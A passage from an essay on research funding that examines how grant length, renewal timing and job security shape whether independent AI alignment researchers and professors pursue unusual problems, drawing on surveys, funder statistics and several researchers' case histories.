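These answers are about hypothetical grants, and nobody had to act on them. Only 3.3% of the professors whom Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although those who did had similar publication and grant records to the rest. The respondents seem to have reported their salaries truthfully, but it is harder to predict how one would use an unexpected ten-year grant. Professors also had to choose exactly two changes, so an option could lose support because another became more attractive. Each professor also decided what counted as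 risky, so a cautious researcher might have had in mind a project that a bolder colleague would consider routine.

This experiment randomized grant length but not tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that job security, reputation or resources could explain why tenured professors responded differently. If reputation is the explanation, giving an unknown researcher a permanent job would not make a longer grant more effective. They think grant design probably affects who applies more than what recipients do.

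### Money that needs no panel's approval

A funder could also let researchers choose projects without a panel's approval. Japanese universities traditionally did this with block funding, a research allowance that doesn't depend on a proposal or on past results. Professors there can also compete for project grants.

For *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) asked scientists in Japan how they had paid for the research behind a particular paper published between 2001 and 2006. Their analysis covers 1,399 papers. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from competitive sources. They scored each paper's novelty from its references, much as Tripodi and colleagues did.

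On average, competitively funded papers were more novel than block-funded ones, which goes against the common complaint that panels fund only safe research. But among assistant professors and women, the block-funded papers were more novel. Wang and colleagues argue that reviewers accept unusual ideas more readily from people with high status, so those with low status either fail to get money for such ideas or learn not to propose them.

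The assistant professors in this study had more job security than untenured Americans do. Until reforms that began around 2000, junior researchers in Japan had to compete for promotion but generally didn't risk unemployment if they failed to win it. If Wang and colleagues are right, a fairly safe salary did not free these researchers from pressure to conform, because they still had to convince a panel to fund their experiments. An American professor with tenure can face the same difficulty. Nintil points out that tenure usually covers nine months' salary and none of the cost of materials or assistants.

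The comparison has the usual weakness that researchers chose which money to use for which idea. A junior scientist with a strange idea and an ordinary one would sensibly propose the ordinary one to a panel and pay for the strange one from the allowance. The block-funded paper would then be more novel even if the allowance did not change how the scientist thought. Still, the strange project might never have happened without money that required no approval. The allowance was also small, roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year for a professor's whole group by one estimate, and the senior professor may have decided how to spend it.

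### When a laboratory's only grant runs out

The evidence so far concerns professors, most of whom would still have a salary if a grant ended, unlike many of the people they employ. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories whose standard NIH grant came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and was eventually renewed. In more than a fifth of cases, the new money arrived over 30 days after the old grant ended.

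Tham and colleagues used tax and employment records to follow everyone paid by these grants, and compared laboratories that had a gap in funding with similar ones that didn't. In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. Among graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the additional people without American jobs had apparently left the country, and nearly nine in ten published less than before.

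Professors' employment did not change, which Tham and colleagues attribute to their long contracts with universities. Gaps also had no measurable effect in laboratories with several of these grants. This makes it less likely that a general decline explains the effect in the other laboratories, since it should have shown up in the better-funded ones too. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came through.

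The study covers employment, earnings and publications but not the choice of problems. It is relevant to unusual research because someone has to be there to do it. A professor with a permanent job and a single grant can survive a gap in funding, but the postdoc who understands the experiment may leave. The postdoc's security depends less on the grant's official length than on whether other money can cover a delay of a month or two.

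### Why a longer grant may need a lasting job behind it

An untenured professor with a ten-year grant still has to satisfy the university within a few years. In Myers and Tham's survey, professors on probation were on average about two and a half years from their tenure decision, and those off the tenure track had contracts of about the same length. The table uses round but realistic numbers to show how doubling a grant's length affects three kinds of researcher.

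| Researcher | Next decision about the job | End of the grant, before and after doubling | First deadline, before and after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | None | 3 years, then 6 | 3 years, then 6 |
| Untenured professor | 2.5 years | 3 years, then 6 | 2.5 years in both cases |
| Independent researcher | None apart from the grant | 1 year, then 2 | 1 year, then 2 |

The longer grant doesn't postpone the first decision that could end the untenured professor's job, so it would still be rational for that professor to choose projects that will look good in two and a half years. The tenured professor's only deadline was the end of the grant, so extending it creates time for a slow or risky project. This would explain why longer grants encouraged risk only among tenured professors. The Howard Hughes results are also consistent with this explanation, because the institute appointed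 only people who had tenure or were on the tenure track, and most were close to a tenure decision.

If this explanation is right, a longer grant may change little for researchers without a permanent job. But this may not apply to independent researchers, because the grant is their job. No university will evaluate them partway through the grant, and doubling its length doubles how long their income is secure. A two-year grant without a midpoint review therefore lets them return to a safer project if an unusual one fails in the first year, as a secure researcher can in Manso's model.

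Professors' reluctance to trade money for time is also a poor guide to what independent researchers want. The survey's imaginary grants could become longer without becoming larger because the university kept paying most of the professor's salary. If an independent researcher's grant lasted twice as long for the same total, their annual income would halve. For them, an extra year is worth roughly a year's living costs, which is probably much more than 7% of the grant.

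Longer grants may also do less for independent researchers. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants had an especially weak effect on risk-taking among professors off the tenure track. Like independent researchers, these professors have no permanent post to look forward to, although most have an employer who might not renew their contract before the grant ends. An independent researcher also loses more when the money stops. A Howard Hughes investigator whom the institute dropped had two more years of support and usually still had a university post, while an independent researcher would be in much the same position as the postdocs in Tham and colleagues' study. With six months left on a three-year grant, they would have as much reason to produce something that funders recognise as anyone with six months left on a one-year grant.

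## How short grants shape what independent alignment researchers do

A researcher living on a 12-month grant has less than 12 months to earn the next one. Funders need time to decide and pay, so the researcher has to apply while the work is still under way.

### A year on a grant

Suppose a one-year grant starts in January and the next funder will take three months from application to payment. The researcher spends January reading, setting up software and settling the plan, then starts the main work in February. By August they need something that a stranger could judge, and they spend much of September writing it up. They apply at the end of September, nine months into the grant.

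From October to December the researcher still has an income and can keep working, but starting a long project would be rash, and a sensible person might begin looking at job advertisements. If the funder says no or decides late, the income stops at the end of December. If the funder takes six months to decide rather than three, the researcher has to apply at the end of June, with only six months of work to show.

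The table shows how many months of work a researcher can do before applying, if there is to be no gap in income.

| Time from application to payment | 6-month grant | 12-month grant | 24-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| 3 months | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 6 months | 0 | 6 | 18 |

If a funder takes six months to decide, someone on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one on the first day to avoid a gap in funding. The wait can also affect which projects make sense. On a one-year grant, a project that takes ten months to produce anything readable could support a renewal if the funder answers within a month, but not if the funder takes three.

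Researchers have the least time to produce results before their first renewal. A researcher who applies after nine months and succeeds will apply again a year later, so the second application can include a full year of new work, including whatever they did while waiting for the first decision. The researcher also has the shortest record at the first renewal, which is when evaluators in Holmström's model give new results the most weight.

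Some grant decisions have taken about a month. John Wentworth could expect one in about that time in 2021, and the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Newer arrangements can take longer. *Lightcone Commons*, which announced a platform where several donors split the cost of grants, set a deadline of 22 August 2026 for its first round and promised recommendations by 22 October. Donors then had two months to pay. A researcher whose grant covered the calendar year 2026 therefore had to apply by late August to receive new money before that grant ended. Anyone who missed the deadline would go into the next round, three months later, and at the same pace might not have money until late March.

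The platform softens this in two ways. Applicants can keep editing their proposals after submitting them, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, so a result from September might still count. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round funds the same project, the first part of that money repays the person who made the earlier grant. This is sensible insurance, though it works best for researchers whom one of these grantmakers already knows.

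Missing a deadline matters more when a funder runs fewer rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* said late applicants might be considered in a later round but gave no date. They could still ask for a quicker "speculation grant".

### How many grantees reach a third year

Even if grantees have an 80% chance of renewal each year, only 64% reach a third year and 41% a fifth. At 50%, a quarter reach the third year and 6% the fifth. Grantees spend an average of five years on grants at 80% and two years at 50%.

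One slow project can greatly reduce a researcher's chance of staying funded. Suppose it lowers the chance of the first renewal from 80% to 50%, because there is little to show by September, and the chance of the second renewal is 80% again. The chance of reaching a third year is then 40% instead of 64%. The researcher may well decide that the project is worth this risk, but the drop is large for a result that arrives a few months late.

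Actual renewal rates are hard to determine. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of all applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues describe, and half of those it didn't reject at first glance, but these figures combine new and returning applicants. Returning applicants presumably do better on average, since they have some work to show. But a funder may give a first grant only to find out whether someone is suited to research, in which case a rejection after the first year is an ordinary result.

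Some renewals are close calls. *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives a fictionalised list of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, and the first is a six-month stipend to continue independent research on AI safety.

### What grants pay and who gives them

Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million, averaging about $37,000. Not all of this went to alignment research, as the fund also paid for a novel, work on pandemics and several people's computers. Research stipends included $22,000 for three months, $15,000 for six months and $70,000 for six months. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher with several earlier grants, was to receive $220,000 for a year.

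Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used a rule of thumb that grants should pay 30% less than industry. Higher pay might attract people who wanted money without supervision, while good researchers would go to companies if the pay were much lower. Habryka thought self-employed people should then get 20% to 40% more, because they pay for their own health insurance and some taxes that an employer would cover. A $90,000 grant is therefore worth noticeably less than a $90,000 salary, and leaves less to save for a gap between grants.

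The fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. It had about $3.7 million left when its managers announced its closure in August 2026. They planned to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, accepts applications from individuals at any time. It gives a typical grant size, $10,000 to $150,000, but not a typical length. For someone living on Wentworth's $90,000 a year, that would cover between about six weeks and 20 months. Lightcone Commons also accepts applications from individuals. It expected donors to spend $15 million to $25 million on organisations and individuals in the first round, and it had settled those grants by November.

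Smaller sources of funding exist, but several come with conditions that matter to researchers who need money to live on. On Manifund, people given a budget to distribute have made many grants of between $5,000 and $100,000 since the start of 2025. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing power, but gives priority to people who will work in person in San Francisco or Berlin. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service, which can pay for experiments but not living expenses.

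Fellowships are the obvious fallback when a grant isn't renewed, but most run only once or twice a year and have short application windows. Many of the coming winter's programmes had already closed applications by October, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A grantee who learned on 22 October that Lightcone Commons had turned them down would have been too late to apply to many of them.

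These funders also don't judge entirely separately. Habryka founded Lightcone Commons, other managers of the old fund may evaluate applications there, and the platform imported almost all of the fund's live applications where applicants allowed it. A researcher whom Habryka finds unconvincing may get a fresh hearing from the other evaluators, though not a fully independent one.

Unusual work by individuals also faces legal obstacles, whatever funders think of the idea. In explaining the closure, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that many of the most exciting grants, including some to individuals, created legal work and risk for the charity that housed the fund, and admitted to "shaping what I was willing to consider" around this. The same manager thinks grantmakers rarely know any area well enough to back ideas that others overlook or look down on. EA Funds says it is working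 on better procedures for the legally difficult grants. If it succeeds, some independent researchers could become more secure even if funders' opinions of their ideas stay the same.

### When everyone's renewal became harder at once

Grantees' chances of renewal can fall together, although the renewal arithmetic is based on independent decisions. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a charitable fund that had been giving large sums to AI safety. Grantees across the field, including many who had never taken money from FTX, then had to compete for the remaining funding.

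The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it made earlier that year if it had applied the new standard. In 2023, it also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met the higher standard. Suppose returning grantees were rated like everyone else and had an 80% chance of renewal under the old standard. With work of the same quality, their chance would have fallen to about 58% under the new one, and only about 35% would have received their money without delay.

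Applications to the fund rose as its money shrank. It received about 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. In July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about that much every month. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant said that four months had passed without a decision or a reply to two emails. The fund apologised. The 29-day median, though accurate, would therefore have been a poor basis for planning rent in 2023.

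Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. It offered to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and *EA Funds organisational update* reports that donors had used up the offer by late December 2023. The matching money helped, but by then more than a year had passed since FTX collapsed, and many independent researchers don't have enough savings to live on for a year.

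The field suffers more when grantees share a funding risk than when each faces the same risk separately. If 100 grantees each have an 80% chance of renewal and the decisions are independent, around 80 will continue, and fewer than 70 would be surprising. If instead all funding disappears in one year out of five, each person's chance is still 80%, but in the bad year all 100 lose their grants and look for the same few jobs. Savings help more in that situation than a second funder with the same donors.

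Such a shock needn't push anyone towards conventional topics, because an empty fund can't support popular projects either. The higher standard might have had more influence, since it removed the projects that managers rated barely good enough, and I expect unusual proposals were common among those.

A crash in the value of AI companies is another shock that could hit many of the field's funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. The same goes for employees of the AI companies, whose giving many funders now expect to grow enormously. Another respondent thought a crash might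 matter less than it seems, because safety funding would also be less urgent if AI slowed down. That may be right for the field, but a researcher halfway through a two-year problem could still lose their funding.

### What four researchers did

Insecure funding can make researchers change their project, cut it short or leave the field. Each of these reduces the number of long, unusual projects, so counting projects can't show which one happened, though first-hand accounts partly can.

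The four accounts here come from people who chose to describe their finances in public. Successful researchers write to encourage others, and people who are leaving write to explain why. Someone who swapped an odd idea for a fundable one has little reason to write about it, and may not think of it that way. These accounts therefore probably miss such swaps, which matter most to this question, and four people are too few to show how common any effect is.

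Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, after trying a few other things. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* gives no sign that grants pushed him towards a safer topic. He thought nobody yet had the right framing of alignment, and saw not being tied to an older researcher's framing as a great advantage of independent work. His own ideas drew on economics, systems biology and statistical mechanics.

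Applying for the grants did take time. Wentworth's applications were quick only because he had already explained his strategy at length in public. He was also writing when the Long-Term Future Fund said it had too few good projects to fund, so an able researcher had less to fear from a renewal than in 2023.

Abram Demski studies how an AI that can change itself could trust what it will become, a question few others work on. Grants and donations covered 2025 and 2026, and Demski had further money beyond that. An earlier paper had treated an agent's changes to itself as a special kind of action with known effects. In 2025 Demski published a sequel in which any action might disrupt the agent's thinking. Demski also taught four junior researchers and wrote a post every day for a month. In January 2026 Demski began raising money for 2027, almost a year before the existing grants ran out.

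Nothing here suggests that Demski changed problems or rushed the result. Two years of funding probably helped, but Demski was already well established, had been working on such questions for years, and might have continued with less. A newcomer with the same two years of funding might have chosen a different problem.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Moehn, 2020) describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from southern Japan. The researcher Paul Christiano funded nine months of this at $5,000 a month, but two other funds then rejected Moehn's applications for more. A training camp in Toronto accepted Moehn and picked Moehn's proposal for one of its teams, but Moehn had no money to live on while it ran. Moehn went back to working in software.

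In Moehn's case, the search for income affected the choice of work, though mostly before the grant. In 2017 Moehn began programming a known planning method to persuade an organisation to offer a job. In retrospect, Moehn thought the biggest strategic mistake was chasing results and jobs from the start instead of first spending two years on the basics of machine learning. According to a later note, doing projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, but jumping between them meant starting from nothing each time.

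Insecurity was one of several causes. Moehn had been more interested in programming languages but chose machine learning because it seemed more relevant to alignment. Moehn also mentions living far from other researchers, wasting time, and finding it hard to tell whether research was any use. A longer grant would have given Moehn more time to study, but it might also have delayed a decision that seems to have come as a relief.

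Coordinal Research is the clearest example of funders' influence, although it was a company rather than a lone researcher. Its founder wanted a system that could take a request such as "repeat this experiment with one change", run the experiment and write a report. Grant applications failed in early 2025. An investor then put in $125,000, more than half of which went on computing and contractors. The rest couldn't have paid two people in the San Francisco area for more than six months. Meanwhile, the founder spent around $5,000 a month from savings and complained of six-month grant cycles in which funders made no contact.

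In the autumn of 2025 the company shifted to tools for overseeing AI agents, which looked easier to sell. The founder later went back to the original plan and in early 2026 ran the system on a benchmark of AI research tasks, partly to win over Coefficient Giving. The average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62 in a month, at a computing cost of about $30,000. In April, after about four months of discussion, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget because the team had too little research experience.

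The founder concluded that the company should have aimed for results of this kind six to ten months earlier. Aiming for a benchmark that funders would recognise could be called conformity, but it was also good practice, because a benchmark shows whether a system works, and a friend who tried the company's app couldn't figure out how to use it. Two splits between co-founders and the rapid progress of commercial coding tools also hurt the company. With more patient funding, it would not have turned towards saleable products, but it might still have failed.

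Of the three effects, the four accounts give the best evidence that people leave the field or wind projects down. They give some evidence that people change projects to please employers, customers or funders. None describes cutting a long project down to fit a grant, though Moehn's jumping about comes close.

Wentworth and Demski kept working on unusual problems, and both had support besides their current grant. Wentworth had savings or other means for the first year. They also did theoretical work that needed little equipment, and funders came to know them. Any of these factors could explain why they differed from Moehn and Coordinal. The professors' answers in Myers and Tham's survey don't settle the question either, because most of those professors had a salary with or without the grant.

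### What short grants make possible

Short grants also help newcomers enter the field. A funder who had to promise five years of income would want more evidence than a newcomer with a strange idea can offer. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and hopes that a few great successes will make up for the rest. It thinks many of the best projects will be ones it would never have known to ask for.

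Suppose a funder has $600,000, a researcher costs $50,000 a year, and each untried applicant has a 10% chance of having a really good idea. The funder could support four people for three years each, with a 34% chance that at least one of them has such an idea. Or it could support ten people for one year and keep $100,000 to give the best of them two more years, which raises the chance to 65%.

This depends on recognising the good idea in time. If only 41% of good ideas show their promise within the first year, the two plans are equally likely to find one, and below that the longer grants do better. If the funder takes three months to decide, an idea has only nine months to show its promise. Short grants are therefore good for finding unusual ideas that show early signs of working, but bad for finding slow ones. The example also assumes that people propose the same ideas under either plan,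 as does the model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues.

Turner's career fits the hopeful version. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, before approving the grant of $220,000. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of this research, but Turner had found more in it than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought that work that proves an evaluator partly wrong was especially worth rewarding. Habryka called these "probably among the best grants" the fund had made in recent years, a view that an employer with a fixed agenda might not have shared.

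It helped that, within a year or so, Turner produced things Habryka could learn from. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents was harder to judge, because Habryka had engaged little with its central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them simply. The fund still paid half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. The fund based its decision largely on good references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. Kosoy got fairly long support for an unusual agenda, but a newcomer could hardly have got it on the same terms.

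The fund also backed untried people. It gave $167,480 to a team of four with no established research record, who wanted to extend a published method for detecting whether a language model believes what it says. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, didn't find the ideas amazing but thought they were reasonable to try, and two known researchers had recommended the team. The fund also gave $50,000 to Joseph Bloom to study the inner workings of a small decision-making network. Larsen would have preferred Bloom to work in an organisation but knew such jobs were scarce.

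Both grants funded people whom no employer had hired. Neither project was especially unusual, since both built on methods that other researchers already used. An anonymous grantee who received $55,000 to combine neuroscience with AI safety may be a better example of unconventional research, judging from a one-line description.

People without a track record may also be less original than they think. Wentworth quotes the researcher Adam Shimi's remark that most people who look for a direction nobody has tried end up in "the most obvious direction which everyone else has tried". Wentworth advises using knowledge that others in the field lack. Ten small grants to people from different fields might therefore produce more distinct ideas than a hundred to people with the same background.

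How much a small grant can do depends on what the idea costs to try. Coordinal's founder came to think that a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, because it keeps people going without letting them finish. The company's $125,000 was too little to build a research platform, but it would have supported a theorist living on $90,000 a year for more than 16 months.

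## Whether secure alignment researchers choose more unusual problems

No published study links the security of alignment researchers' income to the problems they choose. A survey could make a start by asking researchers what kind of post they hold and what they work on, but the surveys so far are too small. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covered about 125 alignment researchers, whose employers included OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and AI Safety Camp. If one in ten of them worked on a rare problem, that would leave about 12 people to compare across six or seven types of post. Another survey, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked both questions but got only 22 answers, some from people with more than one kind of post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gathers the public information available in April 2026 on jobs and hiring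 in the field. It reports many gaps and says the only sources are often outdated or unreliable.

### Who works on the rarest agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives rough headcounts for most of its agendas. By these estimates, 18 of the roughly 70 agendas have ten or fewer people working on them, and the people named under those 18 hold almost every kind of post. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs a team that tries to prove that safety methods would work given unlimited resources. Alex Turner, now at Google DeepMind, studies whether stories about badly behaved AI in training data teach AI systems to behave badly. Scott Aaronson, a tenured computer scientist at the University of Texas, co-wrote a paper for an agenda on predicting a network's behaviour by reasoning about its structure instead of running it many times. Abram Demski lives on grants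 and donations.

Researchers with secure jobs also work on the most crowded agendas. Max Tegmark, a tenured physicist at MIT, co-wrote several of the year's 44 outputs on sparse coding. He is also listed under a less common agenda, which aims to build AI whose outputs come with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

Finding out whether tenured professors choose unusual problems more often than researchers on short grants requires comparing the share of each group that works on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has 60 tenured professors and 480 researchers on short grants, and that 12 of the professors and 48 of the grantees work on rare agendas. More grantees than professors work on these agendas, but they make up only 10% of their group, compared with 20% for the professors. Nobody has published the group totals needed to calculate the real shares.

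The survey probably also misses unusual work more often when it is by newcomers than when it is by established researchers. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. An unusual paper that didn't use those terms would be included if one of these researchers wrote it, but might be missed if the author was unknown. It is also hard to follow people from one year's survey to the next, because in 2025 the team regrouped the agendas by type of solution and relied less on who led them.

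The survey team labelled most agendas by how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. Of the 18 small agendas, 14 have a label, and 13 of those aim at cases harder than average, compared with only about half of the other labelled agendas. A researcher who expects alignment to be very hard has reason to distrust popular methods, whatever their contract. However, the labels are the team's best guesses, and a reviewer might assume that an odd theory targets a hard case.

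### Whether the job or the problem came first

If security makes people more adventurous, unusual work should begin after the security does. The table gives approximate dates for five people.

| Researcher | Lasting support | Unusual work | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley faculty since 1986 | Alignment centre, 2016 | Support, by decades |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal faculty since 1993 | Scientist AI, 2025 | Support, by decades |
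| Nick Bostrom | Own institute at Oxford from 2005 | Writing on dangers of advanced AI, by 2003 | Work, by two years or more |
| Steven Byrnes | Astera Institute from 2022 | Brain-like AI, about 2020 | Work, by about two years |
| A former communications manager at a research nonprofit | None when the work began | Mathematical theory of concepts, 2026 | Work |

Russell had taught at Berkeley for 30 years when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there in 2016. The centre is known for the assistance game, in which a machine doesn't know what a person wants and has to learn it from what the person does. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Russell's job was no safer in 2016 than in 2006, so tenure can't explain the timing. Outside money may explain part of it, since Open Philanthropy gave the new centre about $5.6 million. Dylan Hadfield-Menell,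 a doctoral student, was first author of the 2016 paper that introduced the idea, so a professor's security may have helped a junior colleague as much as the professor. The paper had a young first author and a senior last author, the combination that Packalen and Bhattacharya found most open to new ideas in biomedicine.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, turned to safety in 2023, after the rapid progress of language models convinced him that the danger was closer than he had thought. In 2025 he proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to check actions proposed by an AI they trusted less. He then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that only one to ten people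 work on this agenda, but lists six funders, including the Gates Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. An unknown researcher with the same proposal probably wouldn't have found even one funder.

Tenure may still have mattered to Russell and Bengio by leaving them free to work on alignment once they had changed their minds. But thousands of other computer scientists had the same freedom. Krueger told Transformer that, until recently, most academics thought alignment was very fringe. Many of those academics had tenure. Professors with secure jobs who considered alignment and then went back to their earlier work are much harder to think of than Russell and Bengio, who are famous.

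The other three took up their problems without waiting for job security. Bostrom was a postdoc on a fixed-term fellowship in 2003, when he published the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Byrnes began writing about brain-like AI in his spare time while working in physics, then lived on grants before joining the Astera Institute, a private research foundation. The former communications manager left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study John Wentworth's theory of how minds form concepts, and started on 1 January 2026 with no employer and a grant application still undecided.

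Byrnes has now spent four years at Astera on a question with no benchmark. Lasting support didn't make him choose the question, but without it he might have had to drop it. The table doesn't include people who did drop such questions, because people rarely write about the agendas of researchers who left the field.

### Two institutions that gave researchers wide freedom

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran from 2005 to 2024 and studied questions that few philosophy or computer science departments would have funded. The website AI Watch credits the institute with comprehensive AI services, a research agenda developed by Eric Drexler. Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of limited services, whereas much alignment research at the time assumed a single agent with its own goals. He had been known for unorthodox ideas about nanotechnology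 since the 1980s, so the institute is very unlikely to have made him unconventional.

The institute's Research Scholars Programme gave people early in their careers two years' salary with only light supervision. If security and freedom make newcomers more adventurous, former scholars should have chosen more unusual problems than similar applicants who were rejected. As far as is publicly known, nobody has made this comparison. The scholars' freedom depended on people outside the institute. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed the institute in 2024.

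MIRI, founded outside academia in 2000, had a different kind of freedom because it lived on donations. It worked on questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. By the early 2020s, large gifts had given it enough money to operate for several years. Yet in 2024 it moved most of its effort to policy and public communication because its leaders no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. It still does a little technical work, according to its former communications manager.

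The members of its main theory team lost their posts in the process, although the organisation was not short of money. An employer's reserves therefore protect a researcher only while the employer believes in the research. The insecurity that followed did not lead two of the team, Demski and Sam Eisenstat, to switch to sparse coding or another popular topic. Demski went from a salary to grants and kept working on self-modifying agents, and Eisenstat published a new theory of concepts in 2025. However, both had spent years on this kind of theory and would have been beginners at anything else.

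### The argument over exploratory PhDs

A PhD is usually the longest guaranteed income available to a newcomer. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (March 2024) that a student is basically guaranteed funding for three to five years. They add that a student with a hands-off supervisor can work on pretty much any topic and has time to try two or more ambitious agendas. The essay mainly reflects the views of Adam Gleave, who finished a PhD at Berkeley in 2022 and went on to run the nonprofit FAR.AI.

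Gleave's claim came up later that year in a dispute about *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a report on hiring based on interviews with 31 people, including researchers, leaders of organisations and funders. Funders of independent researchers said that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. In the comments, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that the field needed those new agendas, and wanted the funders to support bright newcomers for about three years, without requiring a plan and with little evaluation.

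Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the report and a director of MATS, replied that this sounded a lot like an exploratory PhD, and cited Gleave's description. Benson-Tilsen thought such a PhD would work only for students who didn't care what anyone around them thought, including the supervisor who paid them. The Future of Life Institute, which offers PhD fellowships in AI safety, keeps a public list of professors interested in the subject. Benson-Tilsen knew something about roughly a dozen of them and guessed that about 1.5 would be happy to supervise truly exploratory work. Others might say they would, because professors have an incentive to say whatever brings in funding for students.

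The figure of 1.5 is a sum of probabilities. Benson-Tilsen later explained that David Krueger accounted for about 0.7 of it, which leaves 0.8 for the other eleven or so. On these figures, a student who chose a supervisor from the dozen at random would have about a 13% chance of real freedom, while a student who chose Krueger would have a 70% chance. These figures are based on one person's impressions, which Benson-Tilsen admitted could be wrong.

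A third participant agreed that Krueger would be among the best supervisors for such a student, but doubted that a good supervisor was enough. The student would still spend every day among people doing ordinary machine learning. The participant also wondered whether even 5 or 10 of the 213 open problems listed by Krueger and others could lead to progress on the hardest parts of alignment.

Even with far more money to give out, Kidd was not sure that no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years would be a good use of it, since recipients might lack mentors and a way to tell whether they were making progress. Gleave and colleagues raise the same concern about working alone, because testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often say within a week whether it looks promising. In Manso's model, too, a secure researcher has no reason to explore if feedback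 comes too late to act on. But mentors can also steer students away from ideas that only look like dead ends.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than it may seem. Gleave and colleagues accept that many students waste their freedom on "safe, incremental work". They see it as an advantage that supervisors want their students to publish well-known papers and get top jobs, while Benson-Tilsen thinks exploratory students need to escape that pressure. A PhD secures students' income for several years, but they still depend on their supervisor's approval and, at the end, on references. If Benson-Tilsen is right about the professors, longer funding would do little for newcomers unless they also had more freedom to choose whose approval they depend on.

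### Other reasons why security and unusual work might go together

Even if a good survey found that secure researchers had more unusual agendas, the reason might be that unusual people look for independence. Such people would choose their problems before they had security and keep them if they lost it, as Bostrom, Byrnes and Demski did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said of researchers in general that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". But one former employee said that OpenAI's publication review discouraged people from some projects. Both may be right if researchers insist on their general subject but are flexible about which paper they write next.

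Fame is another possible cause, since it brings job offers and also makes people take strange proposals seriously. One could separate fame from security by studying people who are secure but not famous, such as a tenured professor at a little-known university or an engineer who has saved enough at an AI company to live for several years. If security is what matters, they should choose problems about as unusual as Bengio's. They rarely appear in lists of notable agendas, but this is weak evidence because those lists start from well-known names.

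A senior researcher's agenda can also become unconventional because the field changes while the agenda stays the same. When MIRI was one of very few organisations working on alignment, the question of how a self-modifying AI could keep its aims was close to the centre of the field. Hundreds of people have since joined to study language models, so a researcher who still works on the old question now has a rare agenda. That researcher might be stubborn, like Prendergast and Stole's older managers, or might be right. Demski has described research partners slowly drifting apart over a decade because their tastes differed. If that is common, long careers would make a field more varied even if nobody felt free to take risks.

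Of these explanations, the search for independence fits the individual histories best. It accounts for both the people who started early and those who carried on after losing a job, while a strong effect of security accounts for neither. But the histories cover only people with enough conviction to become known for an unusual agenda. They leave out anyone with a mild preference for an odd problem who would pursue it with three years' funding but not with one, and there may be many more people like that.

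### What changes if AI may soon replace human researchers

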